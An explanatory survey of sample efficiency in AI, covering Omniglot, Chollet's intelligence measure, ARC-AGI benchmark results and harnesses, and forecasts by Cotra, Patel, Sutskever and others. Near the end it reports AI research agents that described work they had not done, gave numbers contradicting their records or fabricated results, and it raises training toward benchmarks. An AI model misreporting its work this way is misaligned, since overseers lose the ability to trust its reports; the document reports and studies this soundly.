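| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| Prototypical Networks | 13.7 | 30.1 |
| People, without training | 4.5 | – |

Removing five-sixths of the alphabets hardly affected the program but raised the two networks' error rates by about 10 and 16 percentage points. The program needed less training data because its designers had built in the knowledge that people draw characters in strokes, which a count of training images leaves out. The people also had prior knowledge, from reading and writing for most of their lives. The similar error rates therefore show that both had suitable prior knowledge for handwriting, but not which of them learns more efficiently.

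The five tasks were classifying characters, dividing a character into strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing a character that fits an alphabet, and inventing one without that constraint. Judges who tried to tell the program's new examples from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues concluded that models were still far from learning concepts as people do. They argued that one model should be able to do all five Omniglot tasks, but researchers had worked mostly on classification, and usually on an easier version that mixes alphabets. On that version, with 20 characters, Prototypical Networks had an error rate of 4.0 per cent, less than a third of their rate on the original task. This figure is not comparable with the human error rate of 4.5 per cent, because people took the harder, original test.

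### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the idea behind such comparisons a general form in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize. Leaving out several weights, his formula is

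$$\text{intelligence}\;\approx\;\underset{T}{\mathrm{average}}\;\frac{\mathrm{GD}_T}{P_T+E_T}.$$

For each task $T$ on which the system reaches a required level of skill, $P_T$ is the share of the solution already contained in the system at the start, and $E_T$ is the share it gets from experience with the task. The generalization difficulty $\mathrm{GD}_T$ is high when the shortest program that handles the training situations helps little in the test situations. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, but one needs half as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that system scores twice as high.

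By this standard, the denominator should include miniImageNet's 38,400 base-class images as well as the five support images. Skill alone means little, because anyone can raise it by supplying more of the solution in advance.

No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so researchers can't calculate this score for a real system. Chollet instead used the definition to guide the design of a test. The test should use tasks that the test-taker has not practised, provide little experience of each, and rely only on prior knowledge that people and machines can share.

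### Grid puzzles

The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. A rule might be that every blue shape falls to the bottom, or that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each puzzle has two to six pairs, so each is a few-shot task with its own rule.

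The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as object persistence, symmetry and counting. Nearly everyone acquires these concepts, so the test is meant to start people and machines with the same useful priors.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run these tests, describes how slowly scores first rose. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that trained further on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5 per cent. Without such help, language models rose only from zero with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers and had been trained on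 the public puzzles, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combine several rules. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 competition with 24.03 per cent on the private puzzles, and the runner-up listed by ARC Prize scored 16.5 per cent. Commercial models, which could not enter because the competition requires entries to run offline, were already ahead. The startup Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, at under eight dollars per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

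A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent mark that unlocked the grand prize.

These scores are harder to interpret than they would have been in 2019. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 have public and private puzzles of the same general kind, and a computer can check any solution. A developer can therefore have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The private puzzles stay secret, but the model has trained on similar ones. miniImageNet has a similar problem because it splits related classes, such as pipe organs and electric guitars, between training and testing.

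The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened to both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark. This shows that the model had learned the format in training, but not how many puzzles it would have failed without that practice.

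### Models that start with nothing but the puzzles

Some researchers avoid the problem by training small models on the puzzles alone. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The training data were about a thousand puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. The model learned a separate embedding to represent each puzzle's rule and shared its other weights across all the puzzles. This is close to meta-learning, because the shared weights learn what the puzzles have in common while a few numbers per puzzle record the differences. It's also weakly transductive, because the model learns from the examples of all the test puzzles together.

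The table gives percentage scores for systems that did not start from a large pretrained model. The first and third rows come from *Explore Before You Solve* (2026).

| System | What it starts with | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, a network with 7 million weights | The puzzles | about 45 | about 8 |
| Vakde's transformer | The puzzles | 44 | 7 |
| CompressARC | The one puzzle it is solving | 20 to 34 | – |
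| AlexNot, with no neural network | Hand-written core knowledge | – | 13.33 |
| A network with 76 million weights | Trained from scratch | – | 35.69 |

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, searches for the programs that most compactly describe a puzzle's example grids, aided by hand-written detectors for concepts such as movement and counting. It used 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, higher than either system had scored alone.

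Pretrained systems are far ahead. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a compressed version of an open language model with 176 billion weights, which wrote and tested a program for each puzzle. It scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, 51.5 points above the 76-million-weight network in the table, which scored 35.69. The gap overstates what the extra prior data contributed, because some of it comes from the larger network and its ability to test its own programs.

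Even so, a small network trained on no text can now solve a third of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, more than the best entry of any kind solved in 2025.

### Games without instructions

Grid puzzles come with examples already chosen, but in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, test-takers have to collect their own. It consists of small turn-based games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and selecting a cell. The player isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning, and so has to explore, work out how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

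The designers tried to remove knowledge that would favour either people or AI systems. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of everyday things, or conventions such as green for "go". Two games were considered too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. The first level teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Random play should almost never succeed after the first level.

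ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has more private games than public ones, to limit practice.

For the human comparison, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people played each game, with about 20 minutes and no instructions. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two players finished all of it. Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the benchmark is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person solves every game.

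### Relative Human Action Efficiency

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes, because each action is also an observation of how the game responds. Thinking is free, as is any computation that leaves the game unchanged. The measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the system with people level by level. The human baseline $h$ for a level comes from ranking the players who finished it by their number of actions and taking the middle one, or the slower of the two middle ones. For a system that takes $a$ actions, the level score in the official scoring code, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, is

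$$S=\min\!\left(1.15,\;\Big(\frac{h}{a}\Big)^2\right).$$

An unfinished level scores zero. Level $l$ has weight $l$, so later levels count for more. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system finishes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E=\min\!\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l},\;\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l}\right),$$

and the final score is the average over all games.

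Suppose a game has five levels and a system finishes the first four.

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | $(h/a)^2$ | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 60 | not finished | – | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 6.70, so the system scores 44.7 per cent. The upper limit for finishing four levels is 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, and does not apply here. (The technical report prints the level score as $\min(1.15, h/a)^2$, which would allow 1.32 for a single level and give this system 48.1 per cent. Its text sets the maximum at 115 per cent, in agreement with the code.)

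Squaring heavily penalizes extra actions. A system that finishes everything with twice the human number of actions scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Tests stop a system at five times the human count, when it could earn at most 4 per cent for the level.

The bonus for fast play is small by comparison. A system reaches the maximum level score by using 7 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline, and using even fewer earns nothing more. The bonus can still make up for a slow level. In a five-level game, a system with the maximum score on the first four levels can take about 20 per cent more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100 per cent.

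The single score also combines two weaknesses. A score of 40 per cent in a five-level game can come from finishing three levels in as many actions as people take and then getting stuck, or from finishing all five in 58 per cent more actions.

### From half a per cent to a hundred

At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. A convolutional network that learned by trial and error which actions change the screen had scored 12.58 per cent in a 2025 preview competition, on a different set of hidden games. The foundation wrote that highly efficient adaptation by machines remained "well outside our reach". The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose runs the foundation analysed in detail, also scored below 1 per cent.

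Scores then rose quickly. The table gives them in per cent. The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
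| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The July figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December figures come from Faisal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

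The competition on the fully private games allows only systems that run offline on modest hardware. Tufa Labs, whose network had also won the preview competition, won with 72.56 per cent. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones, and plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

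The human reference score of 100 per cent is demanding because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's recordings of human play to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably outscored the average tester even with the standard harness, though the 48 per cent seems to refer to the easier public games.

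### What a model remembers between moves

GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two September tests differed by 37 points, though the model presumably had the same weights in both. The two tests' harnesses differ mostly in what they preserve from one move to the next.

| Harness | What the model can use at its next move |
|---|---|
| Official, as OpenAI described it in July | Its recent moves, the resulting screens and its brief replies, up to 175,000 characters |
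| Standard, as ARC Prize described it in September | Notes that it chooses to carry forward |
| Provider's adapter | Its private reasoning from earlier moves, with a summary of older material |
| Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues | A program of the game's rules that it has written and tested |

OpenAI had looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which could finish *Pokémon FireRed*, did so badly on these small puzzles. The official harness kept a record of the model's actions but deleted its private reasoning after each one, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens. A late level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, more than that history could hold.

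OpenAI changed two settings that its own products use. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarizes older material instead of deleting it. Together, the changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and reduced the text it generated to a sixth of the earlier amount.

The later results for GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. With the standard harness, lowering the model's reasoning effort from maximum to medium reduced its score from 62.7 to 38.6 per cent. It also raised the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $48,000, because the model needed more moves. With the provider's adapter, the model could keep its conclusions and had less need to think hard at each move. Its score stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent over the same range of effort, and the test cost less than $20,000.

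### Which score counts

The foundation's official test uses no special software because the foundation wants to measure the model's ability, not the ingenuity of people who build tools for these games. It argues that a generally intelligent system should not need such help. As evidence, it cites a harness from a group at Duke University that lets a model write code to search its own history. The group developed the harness on three public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but on yet another game the model scored zero with or without it.

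Retained reasoning differs because it contains no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply in which Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between providers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

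The provider's adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because no human tester had to forget their reasoning after each key press. A test that makes a model do so measures note-taking as well as learning. The standard harness is useful for comparing models with each other because it is the same for all of them, but it affects some more than others. Gemini 4 Argon scored 48 points lower with it than with its provider's adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, which may partly reflect how well it takes notes.

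Scores from custom harnesses are the hardest to compare with people's. One such harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, Schema scored 98.98 per cent with two Claude models and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6, which scored 13.33 per cent with the official harness. GPT-5.6's weights were the same in both cases, so the model could already do most of the necessary reasoning. But Zeng and colleagues replayed every game that had scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. This makes the scores hard to compare with those of people playing the games for the first time. Scores on the public games are also poor evidence in general, since the foundation has released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

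Such designs carried over to new games in the private competition, which is a better test of transfer. Frieder's system records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files that last throughout a game. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. This weakens the foundation's claim in March that engineered harnesses do not transfer to unseen games. Harnesses may still not transfer to other kinds of tasks, which was the foundation's larger concern.

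Researchers also disagree about which ability holds models back. The foundation meant the games to test reasoning, and took the Duke result as proof that seeing the screen was not the obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the opposite view and introduces an agent called SARBLOH. In one run, the agent finished 143 of the 183 public levels. On the median level it finished, it took 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline, yet it scored only 59.4 per cent overall. Its losses therefore came mainly from unfinished levels rather than slow play. This pattern fits either a failure to make sense of the screen or a failure to guess the goal.

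### What the two sides bring

Counting actions measures how much experience of the game each side used, but not prior knowledge, the other term in Chollet's denominator. The benchmark can control prior knowledge only through the design of its games.

The models may have gained part of that knowledge through practice. The first preview games came out in July 2025 and the 25 public ones in March 2026, so a developer preparing a model for release in September could have trained it on them, or on thousands of similar generated games. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't inspect a company's training data. It also acknowledges a small risk that semi-private games leak when it tests models through companies' servers. The rise from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months therefore combines better general reasoning, better memory between moves and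 an unknown amount of practice. Only the effect of memory has been measured, by the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores.

The foundation also records the fewest actions that would finish each level for a player who already understands the game. The extra actions on a first attempt go to finding out how the game works. Any test-taker should need some of them on an unexplained game, so a model that matched the minimum on its first attempt at game after game would be giving evidence that it already knew the games or similar ones. Action counts relative to the minimum would therefore be more informative about prior practice than the official score, which gives no further credit for using fewer actions beyond 7 per cent below the human baseline.

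People bring prior knowledge of their own. The players were members of the public who had not prepared for the test, but many adults know from other games that an easy first level teaches the controls and that later levels build on it. They had also spent their lives among objects that move, block and contain one another, while a language model has mostly read about such things. The designers count this knowledge of objects as core knowledge and treat it as shared. The foundation chose its games partly because people could finish them, so the comparison covers tasks for which people's prior knowledge works well.

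In its best run, GPT-6 Astra learned these games with fewer observations than most people, by the benchmark's measure, but at more than 16 times the price. The run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The human players received at most $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $21 per game.

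## Sample efficiency in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of when AI systems will do most human work depend partly on how much experience the systems will need to learn something new. A system that learned as quickly as people could move from job to job as they do. If it needed thousands of times more examples, its developers would have to collect data and train it for each kind of work. Forecasters have disagreed about this since 2020, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 partly tests their assumptions.

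### Why efficient learning looked expensive in 2020

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation training "transformative AI" would take, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The estimate starts from biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain. Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he found the report the most informative forecast of transformative AI, with some caveats.

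Her main formula is

$$\text{training computation}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the model performs per second of experience, and $P$ is its number of weights. $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants, which she put at about 1,700 and 0.8. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of pieces of experience the model must train on, and $H$, the effective horizon, is the length of each piece. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of the horizon as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse.

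A model that predicts the next word of a text gets a signal with every word, so its effective horizon can be very short. A model that learns to run a company might get no clear signal for years. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. With her central values of $F=10^{16}$ and $P=3\times10^{14}$, the formula gives these requirements:

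| Effective horizon | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One second | $6\times10^{30}$ |
| One hour | $2\times10^{34}$ |
| One year | $2\times10^{38}$ |

The horizon alone changes the requirement by a factor of about 30 million. That would shift the forecast by seven and a half years if the computation available for training grew tenfold every year, or by nearly 16 years if it grew threefold.

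Cotra gave a four-step argument for a long horizon.

1. Gradient descent learns far more slowly than people. AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years.
2. A transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people, because its work would take it into areas that its training data did not fully cover.
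3. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it much more sample-efficient, so she doubted that they could design an efficient learning algorithm by hand. They would more likely use gradient descent to find a network with a better learning procedure of its own, which is meta-learning.
4. To find out which of two networks learns better, the training process has to let both of them learn something. Evolution compared learners over whole generations, so she took months or years as a first guess at the horizon.

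She illustrated the cost with a system that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed an effective horizon of one hour and a network of about 3 billion weights, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's:

$$3600\times10^{11}\times1700\times(3\times10^{9})^{0.8}\approx2\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This would have cost about $200 million. It implies 65 billion hour-long episodes, or more than seven million years of play. (Cotra prints $10^{11}$ in place of $3\times10^9$. The larger number would give $4\times10^{26}$, but her total fits the smaller one.) She did not count GPT-3's few-shot results as a demonstration of such learning, because a typical person could do most of those tasks in under a minute from the description alone.

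Cotra also listed ways in which the horizon might turn out shorter. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, without waiting for the results. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or learn something on short problems that also works on long ones. The slow part of a task may also be simple. In her example, a simulated body has to learn to walk, which takes many weights but gives quick feedback, and then to walk left for 10,000 steps, which takes few weights but gives feedback only at the end. If $N$ weights handle the walking and $M$ the direction, the effective horizon is about

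$$\frac{N\times1+M\times10^4}{N+M}.$$

With a million weights for walking and ten for the direction, that is 1.1 steps, even though the reward comes after 10,000.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later analysis using data from the research group Epoch AI found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which depends on spending, chip prices and the length of training runs, among other things. This error had nothing to do with learning. Faster growth brings the date forward even if her estimate of the requirement was right.

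### Learning on the job

By 2025, language models could pass difficult examinations but had replaced few workers. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel attributed this to a lack of continual learning, meaning that models do not get better at a job by doing it. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and choose clips, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He thought a human editor would have started at a similar level and improved. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

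One of his examples suggests that the problem was not simply poor learning from examples. When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad, but they became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs himself. This improvement was lost by the end of the session. In few-shot learning terms, the model learned from a small support set and then discarded what it had learned, as every method on miniImageNet does after each episode.

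Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers design training tasks with public tests in mind, which would explain why models' test scores exceed their practical usefulness. Few-shot benchmarks have a milder form of this problem when their base classes resemble their novel classes.

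Sutskever accepts that evolution has given people prior knowledge that helps them learn sight and movement quickly. But he argues that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and that these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people may have a better learning algorithm. However, an adult who takes up programming already has language, a sense of quantity and years of schooling, which weakens the inference. The Omniglot comparison has the same problem, because the people tested also had earlier learning to draw on.

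He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, and expected a system that learns like a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. According to The Decoder, he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

In a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on how AI companies train their models. The companies were training one skill after another, using tasks with checkable answers, and Patel thought this would be pointless if a system that learned like a person were close. But a company could reasonably expect such a system within a few years and still train particular skills in the meantime, because it can sell models with those skills now.

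### Replies to Patel

Three replies to Patel's June essay disagree with him about different things.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted most of the argument but expected an earlier date. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, and Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to take over much of AI research first, speeding up discoveries that would otherwise take years. He also expected the change to be gradual, with companies retraining their models on recent work every week and later every day.

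Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the difference between how models and people learn was one of degree. In his view, people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thought models did worse because they judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but that they were improving at both. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for models in most work. In software engineering, models then failed to match people who had only three hours, too little time for learning from experience to matter much.

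Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought Patel had not yet tried hard enough. He suggested that a user can collect good examples of edited paragraphs and put them in every prompt, or leave comments in a program that explain why a piece of code must stay. These proposals amount to storing a support set and reusing it, which works best when good examples are easy to write down. Companies also invest heavily in people, and some employees are not profitable for years. Mowshowitz would have bet on earlier dates than Patel's.

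Mowshowitz also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who expected the limitation to hold until someone found a "magic trick". His example of such a trick was reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, the method behind OpenAI's o1.

### Counting everything a learner has seen

How the sample efficiency of models compares with that of people depends on which data are counted. Cotra calculated that a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take 150,000 years to read at the same speed. Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, so the organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training language models on little text, set their main limit at 100 million words. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, Meta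 trained Llama 3 on over 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

The best entries in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Better network design can therefore greatly reduce the data needed to do well on tests of basic language ability, though such small models know far less about the world.

The table compares a person and a frontier model learning an unfamiliar game, with progressively more of each learner's past included.

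| What counts as data | Which learner used less |
|---|---|
| Moves in the new game | GPT-6 Astra, on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| Moves, and all text read or heard beforehand | The person, by a factor of many thousands |
| Moves, text, and everything seen, heard and touched | Unclear, because there is no agreed way to add a child's sensory experience to a count of words |
| All of this, and the evolution of the brain | Unclear, because the genome passes on only a small summary of evolution's trials |

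Dividing prior data by the number of tasks it is used for can change the ranking again. If a learner uses $D$ words of prior data for $n$ tasks and needs $d$ more words for each new task, the total per task is $d+D/n$. Suppose a person has 100 million words of prior data and learns 1,000 different tasks in a lifetime, which is 100,000 words of prior data per task. A model with 10 trillion words of prior data reaches the same figure after 100 million tasks. Its copies may well handle that many requests, but not that many different kinds of task.

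Greenblatt made a similar comparison for computation. He estimated that a human brain uses perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP over a lifetime, and in June 2025 he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could match the best human learners while using as little computation as a brain, existing training runs would already produce systems far beyond people. He concluded that models either cannot yet match human sample efficiency or would need much more computation per example to do so.

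### Two models of progress

Behind these disagreements are two different pictures of how sample efficiency improves.

Under the new-idea model, the number of examples a system needs for a new task depends mostly on its learning algorithm. Larger training runs add skills, but learning something new stays slow until researchers find a better algorithm. Sutskever holds a version of this view. Cotra also held one when she judged that gradient descent was not on track to learn as people do, although she expected meta-learning to get around the problem.

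Under the prior-data model, the same learning procedure needs fewer examples as prior data and training improve. The embedding calculation is a small example, in which a better backbone cut the one-shot error with the same classifier. Greenblatt's view is close to this, as is the finding that few-shot accuracy depends more on the choice of pretrained model than on the method of adapting it.

| Question | New-idea model | Prior-data model |
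|---|---|---|
| Do larger models learn unfamiliar tasks from less experience? | Hardly, until the idea arrives | Yes, with each generation |
| Where does progress appear? | Mainly in skills that developers trained, then everywhere at once | Soonest near the training data, later elsewhere |
| How much total data does training take? | Far less after the idea arrives | It stays very large |

The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the prior-data model better on the first question. Under the official or standard harness, the scores of Anthropic's models rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent between March and December 2026. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so by its own standard the higher scores are progress on the right quantity.

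The results cannot rule out the new-idea model, because outsiders do not know how developers trained these AI systems, and a company may have found a better training method without announcing it. Practice on similar games may also explain part of the rise, and better memory between moves certainly does, which neither model predicts.

Several forecasters had given dates before the scores rose. Willison wrote in October 2025 that Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, expected it to take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee or intern.

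| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Cotra | About $200 million to train a system that learns a new video game as fast as a person |
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds by 2032 of learning on the job like a person |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | About a decade until agents can work like an employee |
| November 2025 | Sutskever | 5 to 20 years until a system learns like a person |

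None of these people forecast ARC-AGI-3 scores, and only Cotra's example is close to what the benchmark measures. The skill she described arrived six years later, but for games that take minutes instead of hours. If training runs passed $10^{27}$ FLOP, the models with this skill were trained with at least 50 times the computation she estimated, though they were also trained to do much else. Developers do not publish how much of that training consisted of long interactive episodes, so it is unclear whether efficient learning required long-horizon training or came from one of the shortcuts on her list.

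The other four forecasts concern months of work. People took a median of 7.4 minutes per attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game, while Patel's example is a video editor who has worked for him for six months. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, or some 8,000 times as long as an attempt at a game. Rapid progress on the games is a reason to expect earlier dates than Patel's or Sutskever's, but it does not show that either was wrong.

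### Work that is hard to check

Unlike many jobs, an ARC-AGI-3 game also shows clearly when a player has finished a level. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, but still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Part of their evidence comes from an experiment that Kapoor's group calls shadow evaluation. Huxiu (2026) republished a *Nature* report on it as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*. Kapoor's group took the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent study them from scratch. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question. The researchers who wrote the original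 papers scored its work 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other.

The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a plausible review of earlier work and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, reviewed its own work too leniently, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. These are failures to learn from results it already had, and they match the weakness in self-judgement that Greenblatt described. Some experts told *Nature* that a stricter harness would fix part of the problem, and Kapoor's group is still improving its own harness.

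Two other evaluations from October 2026 had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine frontier agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, in directions that scientists at US national laboratories had proposed but not published. None of the agents' 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains.

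Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models. Code is usually easier to test than research, so verifiability does not explain every weakness, and difficulty and unfamiliarity must matter too.

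These studies test what an agent can do when it starts a project, whereas Patel's forecast is about whether an agent improves over months in one job. The two-trial exam described earlier comes closer to testing this, but it measures only one repetition.

### Forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

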